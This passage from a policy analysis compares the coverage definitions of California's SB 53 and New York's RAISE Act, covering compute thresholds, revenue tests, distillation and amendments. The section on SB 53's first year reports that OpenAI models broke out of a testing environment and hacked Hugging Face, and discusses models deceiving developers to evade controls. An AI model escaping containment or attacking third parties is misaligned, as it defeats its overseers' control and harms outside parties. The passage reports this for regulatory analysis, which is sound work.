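Like the EU, SB 53 also counts compute used after pre-training. In AGORA's copy, the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". (Reinforcement learning is training by reward, which developers use heavily after pre-training.)

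This is clear enough for a company improving its own model. Suppose it pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each taking another 1.2 × 10^25. The total is 9.4 × 10^25 after the second update and 1.06 × 10^26 after the third, so the third update makes the company a frontier developer. The company has to keep a running count for each family of models, and it may cross the threshold with a routine update.

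It is much less clear whether a company that modifies somebody else's model is a frontier developer. Suppose company A publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and company B uses another 5 × 10^25 to train it further. The modified model has had 2.5 × 10^26 operations in all, so it looks like a frontier model.

B is probably not a frontier developer. The definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and B has used only a quarter of what A did. But the threshold's counting rule adds "the original training run" without specifying whose run it was. If B inherits A's operations, even a small amount of fine-tuning would make B a frontier developer, along with anyone else who fine-tunes the model. The legislature is unlikely to have intended that, since it kept raising the revenue threshold to protect small companies.

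The words "the developer applies" help a little. The July committee's wording lacked them and counted modifications without specifying who made them. Read literally, it could have pushed A over the threshold because other people had fine-tuned A's published model. The September wording seems to rule that out, but still leaves unclear whether B starts from zero.

If B's count does start from zero, B could spend 9 × 10^25 operations modifying A's open model, which costs about $125 million at $2 per chip-hour, and release the result with no duties under SB 53. SB 1047's final text would have made B responsible for the result from 3 × 10^25 operations, or about $42 million. A would not have to publish a transparency report on B's version either, because A's duty arises when A itself releases a modified model.

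A smaller gap in the opposite direction is that the definitions count affiliates' revenue but do not add up their compute. Two subsidiaries of one parent might each stay below 10^26 operations if one did the pre-training and the other the reinforcement learning. A court would probably disregard a split made for that purpose, although the text does not make that easy.

### Where capability went

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which added the revenue test in July, also tried to give capability a bigger role. It had noticed that the working group's examples from Google and OpenAI both relied on thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company would add precautions. Wiener agreed that developers should have to disclose their thresholds. The committee argued that outside experts could then test models against those thresholds and check the companies' reports.

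Part of this survived.

| | Committee's version, July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in the safety plan | State them, how the company tests for them, and what it will do at each one | Describe how the company "approaches" defining and assessing them, and applying precautions |
| Public report on each model | Say whether the model has reached a threshold and what the company did | Summarise the risk assessments and their results |
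| Reaching a threshold for the first time | Report it to the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out or assisting an attack | Only attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Outside checks | Annual audits from 2030 | Describe the company's approach to using third parties |

The third row matters most because it shows the closest SB 53 came to making measured capability a legal trigger. Under the committee's version, a test result would itself have required a company to report to the state. But companies would have set their own thresholds, so one that wanted to avoid reporting could have set them high.

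An odd consequence of the fourth row is that SB 53 does not require companies to have the kind of threshold that the committee quoted from Google as an example of good practice. Google's threshold concerned a model that could "significantly assist" with serious cyberattacks. The enacted definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so helping a human hacker does not count, even if the damage passes $1 billion. Help with biological and chemical weapons remained in the definition, whether or not a human is in charge.

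Under the enacted law, developers set the thresholds and measure their models against them, with outside help if they choose. The state sets no minimum threshold and has no test of its own. The Attorney General cannot argue that a threshold was too high, but can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to stronger security once a model reaches some level of biological ability, and its tests show that the model has reached that level, the commitment is binding.

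The September text is firmer than July's in one respect. July's required a company to "write, implement" and publish its plan, and September's expressly adds "comply with". A company can still word its commitments vaguely. It can also change them, because it has 30 days after a material change to publish the modified framework and its justification. A company that saw a model approaching a threshold could therefore raise the threshold first and explain afterwards. Having to explain the change publicly may be the main deterrent.

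Legislators may not have noticed how much had been removed from the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed, among the bill's contents, a duty to disclose capability thresholds "in protocols and reports" and to document precautions when a model exceeded them. That describes the July version better than the text the senators were voting on.

### The company or the model

SB 53's revenue test is part of a wider debate about what AI law should regulate. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company instead of the model.

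The case for covering companies rather than models is strongest for duties that concern how an organisation behaves. Protecting parameters from theft, deciding how staff may use an unreleased model, and listening to employees who raise an alarm all happen across a company. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover several such subjects, including cybersecurity and internal governance. A company is also easier to identify than a model, because it files accounts and lasts for years, while it can be unclear whether an updated model counts as a new one. A law that covers the company still reaches a product whose gains come from distillation or heavy use of compute at inference, whereas a count of training operations may not.

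The obvious objection to a revenue threshold is the working group's point about DeepSeek, that a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. Annual spending on AI research would be a better measure because it would catch a well-funded start-up with no customers. But companies would have to decide which salaries and chips count as research, and auditors do not already check that figure as they check revenue.

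A company-based law is weakest for open models, because once a developer has published the parameters, its internal governance has no effect on what other people do with them. Someone has to be responsible for the model as it circulates, but SB 53's treatment of companies A and B suggests that a company-based law can easily leave no one responsible.

SB 53 mixes the two approaches, but less helpfully than it might have. The July text came closer to regulating companies, because a large developer's duties extended to its smaller foundation models unless it explained why they were harmless. The enacted duties apply to *frontier models*, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a large developer has a flagship trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a newer model trained with 5 × 10^25 that performs equally well. Under the July text, the developer had to either assess the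 second model's safety or publicly explain why it was left out. Under AGORA's enacted text, the developer does not have to issue a transparency report on that model, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving the model. Compute determines whether a company is covered and which of its models are, while revenue determines how much a frontier developer must do.

This seems to give up the best argument for looking at companies. A large company can afford to assess an efficient model, so concern for start-ups does not explain excluding that model.

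### The first year in force

SB 53 has covered few models so far. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that "only a handful" exceed 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Illinois, the latest state to copy California, adopted the same threshold in July 2026. It also requires annual outside audits of large developers, which California's committee had proposed but the enacted SB 53 lacks. New York has adopted California's definitions too. Mondaq reads all three laws as applying to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based.

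The main test of SB 53 in 2026 concerned what counts as a critical safety incident, rather than which developers the law covers. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI is plainly a large frontier developer, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the July 2025 text had also included damage to property. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack met either condition.

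OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, later asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls". This would add to developers' duties without changing the definitions in SB 53.

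On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Such claims don't depend on the number of operations or on revenue, so they can be brought against a developer of any size, but only after something has gone wrong.

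Two days later Newsom released proposals from a state report prepared with help from experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) says that the state would set mandatory standards, and that licensed independent organisations would develop and run tests based on them. Officials could order a company to halt a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat. Developers would lose some control over how thresholds are set and measured. It is uncertain which companies the standards would cover. UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models, while Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes standards for "all AI companies". The proposals have no force until the legislature acts, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic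 releases* (2026) notes that members cannot introduce new bills before 7 December.

### The yearly review of the definitions

Amendments in September 2025 also removed the Attorney General's power to rewrite the definition. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them. No draft seems to have been public by mid-November 2026.

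In AGORA's copy of the law, the Department must consider whether the definitions still apply to models "at the frontier" and to "well-resourced" developers, and weigh the working group's three practical criteria, slightly reworded. If 200 models pass 10^26 operations by 2030, most will be well behind the frontier, and the Department would have good reason to recommend a higher number. It would find a lower one harder to justify, even if cheap models had become dangerous, because cheap models usually come from developers that are neither at the frontier nor well-resourced. One of the law's opening findings is that such models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need more legislation, which the review is not designed to produce.

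The Department could still have to consider a capability test, because it must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. Trump's order of June 2026 uses classified tests of cyber ability to identify frontier models. Mondaq notes that the order sets no compute figure and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. An executive order is not a law or a regulation in the usual sense, so the Department need not follow it. If Congress or an agency adopted the same approach, the Department would have to weigh it against its other instructions, and outsiders could not verify whether a model met a classified test.

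## The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it: spending and distilled models

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill. The RAISE Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, kept SB 1047's final trigger of 10^26 operations and $100 million and added two tests that neither California bill used. One covered models trained on a stronger model's outputs, and the other added up what a developer had spent on all its frontier models.

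Before deploying a frontier model, a "large developer" had to publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a mass-casualty weapon or from crimes a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

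### The definitions of June 2025

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gives two ways for a model to become a frontier model:

- Paragraph (a) covers a model "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations", "the compute cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars".
- Paragraph (b) covers a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to one that meets paragraph (a), if the new model's own compute cost "exceeds five million dollars".

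A large developer is a person who has trained at least one frontier model and "has spent over one hundred million dollars in compute costs in aggregate" on training frontier models. Universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research. The bill does not index any of these numbers to inflation or let an agency change them. The legislature voted five days before California's working group published its advice to include a way to update thresholds.

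Summaries of the bill disagree about how the $5 million threshold works. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* treats it as a condition on the distilled model. The AI Alliance, an industry group that campaigned against the bill, wrote that the Act applies to developers who spend more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one, as if spending that much were enough to bring a company under the Act.

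Hunton is right about the text that passed, but the $5 million threshold moved during drafting, which probably explains some of the confusion. In the first version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), it was part of the test for a large developer, who had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million. It was still part of that test in the New York State Senate's amended text of 3 June. The legislative tracker Open States dates the version that passed to 9 June.

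| | March to 3 June 2025 | 9 June 2025, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| What must cost over $5 million | At least one of the developer's frontier models | Each distilled model, or it is not a frontier model |
| Compute cost includes | Compute "used in training a model" | Compute used in "the final training run" |
| Duty to write a safety protocol before training | Yes, for anyone about to become a large developer | None |

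The change between the March and June texts mattered most to the largest companies. If a company distilled a $200 million flagship into 40 small models at $200,000 each, all 40 would have been frontier models under the March text, and the company would have had to follow the Act's duties for each of them. Under the June text, none of the 40 would have been a frontier model.

The June version also narrowed the bill for companies that only distil models. Under the March definition, a company that had made one distilled model for $6 million and 50 more for $2 million each had spent $106 million on frontier models, which made it a large developer. Under the June definition, it had spent $6 million, because the $2 million models no longer counted.

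Bores seems to have intended the June rule from the start. In *The RAISE Act*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded while the March text was current, he described the $5 million as money a developer had to spend on the distillation itself.

### How distillation works

Knowledge distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

1. The developer sends the teacher a very large number of questions and tasks and saves its answers. If the developer has the teacher's parameters, it can also save the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word.
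2. The student attempts the same tasks. A computer measures how far its answers are from the teacher's and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the difference.
3. The developer tests the student, finds the subjects where it is weak, and collects more of the teacher's answers on those.

This is supervised learning, which means training on examples that come with the desired answer. It is cheap because the student is small and the teacher has already turned an enormous amount of raw text into clear worked answers. The teacher's probabilities also help because they show which mistakes are plausible, as when it gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% as the capital of Australia.

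Developers often distil their own models. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of cheaper versions made this way. A developer can also distil someone else's model by buying access to it and saving its answers, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing with ChatGPT.

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations misses the result in both cases. At $2 per chip-hour, the Act's $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/28 of that threshold.

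### A capability test tied to the model's origin

The Act defines knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A regulator would therefore have to compare the two models' capabilities to apply paragraph (b). This brought back part of the idea behind SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause, which Wiener had deleted a year earlier.

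The New York version was easier to apply in some ways. It compared two real models, whereas SB 1047's clause relied on forecasts. After the June amendments, the developer also had no duties until it deployed the student, and by then it could test that model.

Paragraph (b) was also much narrower, because a model's ability counted only if it came from a covered teacher model. Two models could have the same abilities, do the same harm, and each cost $60 million to train. If one developer had used a better algorithm and the other had used a frontier model's answers, paragraph (b) would have covered only the second model.

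There is some reason to treat distilled models differently, because we can expect trouble from them, but that doesn't make models trained in other ways safe. The teacher model's developer has had to test it, so people know which dangers to look for in the student. Distillation may also copy abilities without the safeguards, a risk the Center for Data Innovation (2026) mentions in its comments on a federal bill.

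The Act gives no benchmark, margin or date for judging whether a distilled model, or student, is "similar" to its teacher. Because the student is compared with its teacher, the standard rises as teachers improve. Suppose a new flagship scores 90 on some agreed test, a student distilled from it scores 75, and an older model trained with more than 10^26 operations scores 70. The student may be too far behind its teacher to count as similar, in which case the Act would cover the older, weaker model but not the student.

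The rule would probably also exclude a student model that copied only its teacher's knowledge of chemistry. Bores described the rule as covering a smaller model with performance "as broad" as the original's. That description leaves out the specialised models that worried Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047.

The rest of the definition offers ways around it:

- **Reinforcement learning.** If the teacher grades the student's own answers and the student learns from the grades, the method is arguably not supervised learning.
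- **Size.** The student has to be smaller than the teacher, but the Act doesn't say whether to measure size in parameters or compute. A student as large as its teacher is outside the definition.
- **A second generation.** The teacher has to be a frontier model under paragraph (a). A company that distils a model which is itself distilled has not made a frontier model, however capable the result.

### Proving where a model came from

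To show that a model fell under paragraph (b), the Attorney General would have had to prove that training the teacher took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The Attorney General would also have had to prove that the student learned from the teacher by supervised learning, was smaller and similarly capable, and cost more than $5 million.

Another company often holds the information about the teacher model, so the student model's developer might not know whether its own model was covered. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 required developers to give fine-tuners this kind of information, but the RAISE Act did not.

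Evidence that a student model was trained on a teacher's answers could come from the student's training data, from records of who bought millions of the teacher's answers, or from the student's behaviour. Behaviour is the weakest evidence, because a model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from web pages. Purchase records are better, but a buyer can spread its questions over many accounts. Training data would settle most cases, but the Act required developers to keep records of their safety tests, not of their data, so the Attorney General would normally have had to sue to get it.

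The Act covered any model deployed in the state, and Bores said availability in an app store would be enough. The Attorney General might be able to obtain records from a company in New York, but the law firm memo *New York's RAISE Act* (Burgher Gray, 2026) points out that the office has "no practical means" of obtaining them from a Chinese developer with no American presence. The distillation rule was therefore hardest to enforce against the foreign companies that had prompted it.

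The federal government has since tried to trace distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House claims to have information about "industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. It also describes a House bill that would have the government assess such attacks and name those responsible, and would allow sanctions. A state attorney general mostly can't attempt this without a federal agency's intelligence sources.

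The federal bill also has to separate improper copying from ordinary use, and the Center for Data Innovation complains that its definition of improper copying relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. New York's bill did not need that distinction because the concern was what the student model could do. Paragraph (b) applied whether the developer had permission, had broken a contract or had distilled its own model.

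### Models trained partly on another model's outputs

Most real cases would be less clear than a student model trained entirely on one teacher's output. AI-written text is common on the web, so almost any large collection of recent web text contains some output from a larger model. The definition sets no minimum share for such output, so a literal reading could cover a model trained on a few such pages by accident, provided it ended up about as capable as the larger one.

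A court would probably not read it that way, since "produced by applying knowledge distillation" suggests a deliberate act. The court would still need a rule for cases in between. A developer might train on a public dataset of questions and answers without knowing that a frontier model wrote half of the answers. The Act did not require that the developer know this, or that those answers be the reason the two models had similar abilities.

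It is harder to tell which costs count. Suppose a developer trains a model on ordinary text for $80 million, then spends $2 million training it on a frontier model's answers, which brings it close to the frontier. If the cost of the whole model counts, the total is $82 million and two such models make the developer a large developer, but if only the distillation stage counts, the cost is $2 million and the model is not covered.

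The text supports both readings. It refers to the compute cost "for such model", which suggests the cost of training the whole model, but defines compute cost by "the final training run", which might mean only the last stage. Bores spoke of spending $5 million "in that process", meaning the distillation. On his reading, a developer could do most of the training itself, add a short, cheap distillation stage at the end, and not be covered by the law. This is an obvious way to build a strong model, so the ambiguity could have determined whether the law applied in many cases.

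### Total spending and cost per model

Bores called the $100 million "its own threshold" and explained that it counts spending over all time. It matters only for companies whose frontier models are all distilled, because a model under paragraph (a) costs more than $100 million by definition, so any developer that has trained one has already exceeded the threshold. Bores gave the example of a company that makes 20 distilled models at $5 million each.

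The table shows how far this is from counting everything a developer spends on training. At the table's rate of $2 per chip-hour, 6 × 10^25 operations cost about $83 million.

| Developer's training runs | SB 1047's final test: 10^26 operations and $100 million for one model | $100 million on all training | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, $208 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
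| Five runs of 6 × 10^25, $417 million in all | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The same five runs, each distilling a frontier model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| One distilled model, $83 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Thirty distilled models at $4 million each | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The developer in the second row has spent twice as much as the one in the first, but its total under the Act is zero because none of its models is a frontier model. If training methods improved between its runs, its latest model could easily be better than the first developer's. A test of all training spending would have covered the second developer, but also companies that train many harmless models, such as ones that choose advertisements, and Bores wanted to cover only a handful of developers.

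Counting spending has a clear advantage over SB 53's revenue test because it covers a company with large investments and no sales. Total spending also never falls, so a developer that qualifies as large continues to qualify. But the models that count towards the total get cheaper to make. If the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a student model that costs $20 million one year would cost about $5 million the next and then drop out of the definition.

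The state would also have known little about which developers were near the threshold. The March version of the bill would have required large developers to report their total compute cost to the Attorney General every year, because it set fines as a percentage of that cost. The June texts set fines in dollars and dropped the reporting requirement.

### DeepSeek and the sponsors' reasons

Bores said he wrote the distillation rule "largely in response to DeepSeek". He did not want a law that applied only to the first companies to reach the frontier while others, especially overseas, followed with similar risks. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked what the bill would lose without the rule, given its high financial thresholds. Bores answered that it would not cover anything like DeepSeek.

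Even with the distillation rule, the act would not have covered much. Bores conceded that DeepSeek's V3 fell outside the rule because, in his account, its teacher was OpenAI's o1, which had not taken 10^26 operations. Labenz recalled a reported training cost of about $6 million for V3. That is over the $5 million floor, but a company would need 17 models at that price to reach the $100 million required of a large developer. One cheap, capable distilled model, which was what had alarmed people about DeepSeek, would therefore not have made its developer a large developer even if the teacher had qualified.

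Issie Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (2025), quotes an unnamed source who said a proposal to remove the rule "let China off the hook". That fairly describes the sponsors' aim, but the definitions would have covered DeepSeek only if it had spent far more on distillation than people then believed.

The sponsors set the total so high to keep start-ups out. Bores had seen opponents of earlier bills object that smaller companies would have to comply, and he expected the Act to cover a single-digit number of developers or perhaps slightly more. He exempted academic research because universities are not under the commercial pressure that might tempt a company to skip its own safety plan. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* quotes a similar reason from Gounardes, who said that the bill required "the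 largest companies" to have a plan. A rule aimed at cheap imitators was bound to fit badly with this focus on the largest companies.

### Objections and lobbying

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said after the vote that the bill was broad enough to pose a risk to "smaller companies". Gounardes replied that this "misses the mark", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. The bill's definitions support Gounardes, since they covered no company until it had spent $100 million on frontier models, although a company with few employees could spend that much.

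The AI Alliance objected more specifically that the developer of an open model would have to assess every smaller model distilled from it, which it called an impossibility. The Act required less than this. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk. Duties for the distilled model itself fell on its maker, if the maker was a large developer. Still, nobody can test for every use of a model once its parameters are public, and the standard of "unreasonable risk" left open how much testing was enough.

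The AI Alliance also complained that the Act ignored "model capabilities entirely" and excluded smaller foreign developers solely because they spent less on compute. In making the first claim, the group overlooked the Act's definition of distillation. The second claim is correct, and the same weakness kept DeepSeek out. However, the group wanted the governor not to sign the bill, rather than to extend it to those developers.

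Other opponents spent money but said little about the definitions. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. In December a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. The advertisement attacked the Act for adding to a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, an objection that would apply to almost any trigger New York chose.

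The local industry group Tech:NYC was less critical of the drafting and, according to Lapowsky's sources, told lawmakers it preferred some of the Act's language to SB 53's. The governor's proposal did not reflect those preferences, and the chapter amendment repealed all of the June definitions.

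## The RAISE Act after the governor's changes: New York adopts California's test

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature agreed to replace most of it. The bill had passed in June but reached her only in December. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the changes she insisted on considerably reduced the bill's reach. A New York governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot edit it. Hochul therefore signed the June text, and lawmakers promised to pass her changes the following year, according to a New York Times account cited in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025).

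Legislators introduced the chapter amendment, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, on 6 January 2026. The second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The June text was to take effect 90 days after signing, on 19 March. The amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until eight days after the original date. On a literal reading, the spending and distillation tests were in force in New York for those eight days. This seems to have had no consequences, and law firms had been telling clients since December to expect a 2027 start.

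### Old and new definitions

Until the amendment appeared, lawyers expected more of the June trigger to survive. On 2 January 2026, Jason Loring of the law firm Jones Walker wrote that the law "as it will be implemented" would use a $500 million revenue test to decide which developers were large. He expected that a model would still count as frontier if it used more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, or if it qualified through distillation. Another client alert, *New York's RAISE Act: New Compliance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, also kept the $5 million floor for distilled models. Both relied on the June text and officials' statements about the deal, and the governor's announcement did not mention distillation. Four days after Loring wrote, the amendment repealed and replaced the whole article of law that the RAISE Act had created.

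| | June 2025 text | Chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Any AI model above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million | A foundation model above 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| What the compute figure includes | For cost, the final training run | The original run and the developer's later modifications |
| Distilled model | Covered if its compute cost more than $5 million and it was about as capable as its teacher | No separate rule |
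| Developer with full duties | Had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Had revenue above $500 million last year, with affiliates |
| Developer with lighter duties | None | Any other frontier developer |

The new definitions follow California's almost word for word, including the sentence that leaves it unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model has to count the computing power used to train the original.

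Only some of these changes narrow the law. Dropping the cost floor widens the definition of a frontier model, because 10^26 operations would cost about $71 million in 2026, less than the old floor, on the price assumptions used earlier for SB 1047. Requiring a frontier model to be a general-purpose "foundation model" narrows the definition by excluding specialised models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the revenue test as narrowing the group of large developers. The test does exclude a laboratory that has spent heavily but sold little, which would have had full duties under the June text and now has the lighter ones.

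Those lighter duties are much the same as California's, and here too the Attorney General can apparently seek penalties only from large frontier developers.

The amendment also dropped the June text's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Once the distillation rule was gone, no part of New York's test for coverage compared one model's abilities with another's. Capability remains only in the frameworks that large developers must publish, which must explain their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. New York requires slightly more than California, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" defining and assessing those thresholds, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them.

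### Why New York changed its test

Hochul gave one reason for the changes in her signing memorandum, writing that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The criticism fits the distillation rule, which referred to "similar or equivalent capabilities" without giving a benchmark or a margin. But her remedy was to have developers publish frameworks with standardised criteria, which affects what covered companies do rather than which companies the law covers. The amended law is not very specific about the frameworks either, since it lists ten subjects for them but sets no minimum standard for any.

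The memorandum mentioned modified models once. A developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had altered could explain the limits of what it knew, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's text of the amendment has no such sentence, although it lets a developer correct a report later.

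On the day of signing, the governor announced that the law would build on California's framework and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. That aim would explain the definitions better, because a single benchmark would require New York to give up any test of its own, whatever its merits.

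The sponsors presented the deal as a victory. In the same announcement, Assembly Member Alex Bores said that the law "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways" and that its supporters had defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe it out. State Senator Andrew Gounardes stressed in his own release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that the win had come despite millions in lobbying. In the governor's announcement, neither man mentioned the distillation rule that Bores had written with DeepSeek in mind.

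Ha reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying from the technology industry. That account concerns the bill as a whole and does not show that any company asked for the distillation rule to be removed.

The federal government was also applying pressure. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it as calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones". The order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with that goal. An executive order like this cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to sue the state and win.

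The governor could have copied SB 53 to please the industry, to match California or to avoid a federal lawsuit, and it is hard to tell which motive mattered most. The differences between the two laws are more informative. New York kept the June bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. It also required large developers to register and pay for their supervision, and set higher penalties for repeat violations. Companies probably didn't ask for any of these provisions, and a governor who cared only about uniformity would have left them out. The result looks most like a bargain in which the sponsors gave up their definitions and the ban on releasing dangerous models in exchange for a stronger regulator than California's.

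The evidence that the federal order shaped the definitions is weakest. The order objected to states having different rules, and New York later enacted several that differed. Bores said the law had defeated the president's attempt to stop it, and Hochul has treated federal inaction as a reason to do more. When she announced the start of registration in September 2026, she complained that the Trump administration "continues to ignore the issue of AI safety", according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

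New York made one allowance for federal rules, and it covers only incident reports. Its new office can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one. If Congress adopted a different definition of a frontier model, New York's would stay the same until the legislature changed it.

### The new office and the register

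The amendment created an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The state budget set aside $10.4 million to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Staff from elsewhere in the department had already begun the work.

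DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Each must file a statement giving its names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The statement lasts two years, unless the company transfers a model or the information changes materially.

The law does not require the statement to give a model's training compute or the company's revenue, the two figures that decide whether a company has to file. DIGIT can ask for them, since it prescribes the form. Otherwise New York depends on each company to work out that the law applies. It also did so under earlier AI rules, which California's working group blamed for widespread "null compliance". A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the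 smallest company that has to file, although the Attorney General may also be able to seek larger penalties.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires DIGIT to publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list will show which companies accept that they meet the definition, and a missing name will be easy to notice. Registered companies also have a reason to complain about missing ones, because they share the cost of supervision. If DIGIT charged its whole $10.4 million equally to five companies, each would pay about $2 million, and adding a sixth would save each of the others about $350,000.

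The duty to publish the list begins on 1 January, and no list appears to have been public by late November. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register, but neither reports that a company has done so. A state spokesperson would not tell reporters how New York would pursue a developer that did not register.

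### What the office can change by rule

Davis Wright Tremaine describes DIGIT's rulemaking authority as broad, which is true of the law's duties but less true of its coverage. DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the law, and that section doesn't mention the definitions. The statute sets the thresholds at 10^26 operations and $500 million, so a rule that changed either number would probably not survive a court challenge.

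The office could still clarify vague parts of the definitions, such as which changes to a model are "material" enough to add to its compute total, or whether a company that retrains a published model starts counting compute from zero. In practice, an answer to the second question could matter as much as a new threshold.

DIGIT may also add reporting requirements it thinks would help safety and transparency. This power seems broad enough to let DIGIT require a report whenever a model first reaches one of its developer's own capability thresholds, a duty that California's Assembly committee proposed in July 2025 but the final SB 53 left out. A test result would then trigger a legal duty in New York without any change to the definitions, though only for companies the law already covered. The requirement would work only if companies set meaningful thresholds.

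From 2028, the office must produce an annual report, which may recommend changes to the law. California requires its yearly review to consider whether the definitions still describe the frontier, but New York does not require this of its office.

The state is also gaining some capacity to test models itself through a new research centre at Binghamton University, announced with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, but its results do not affect whether the law covers a model.

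### Proposals to extend the law

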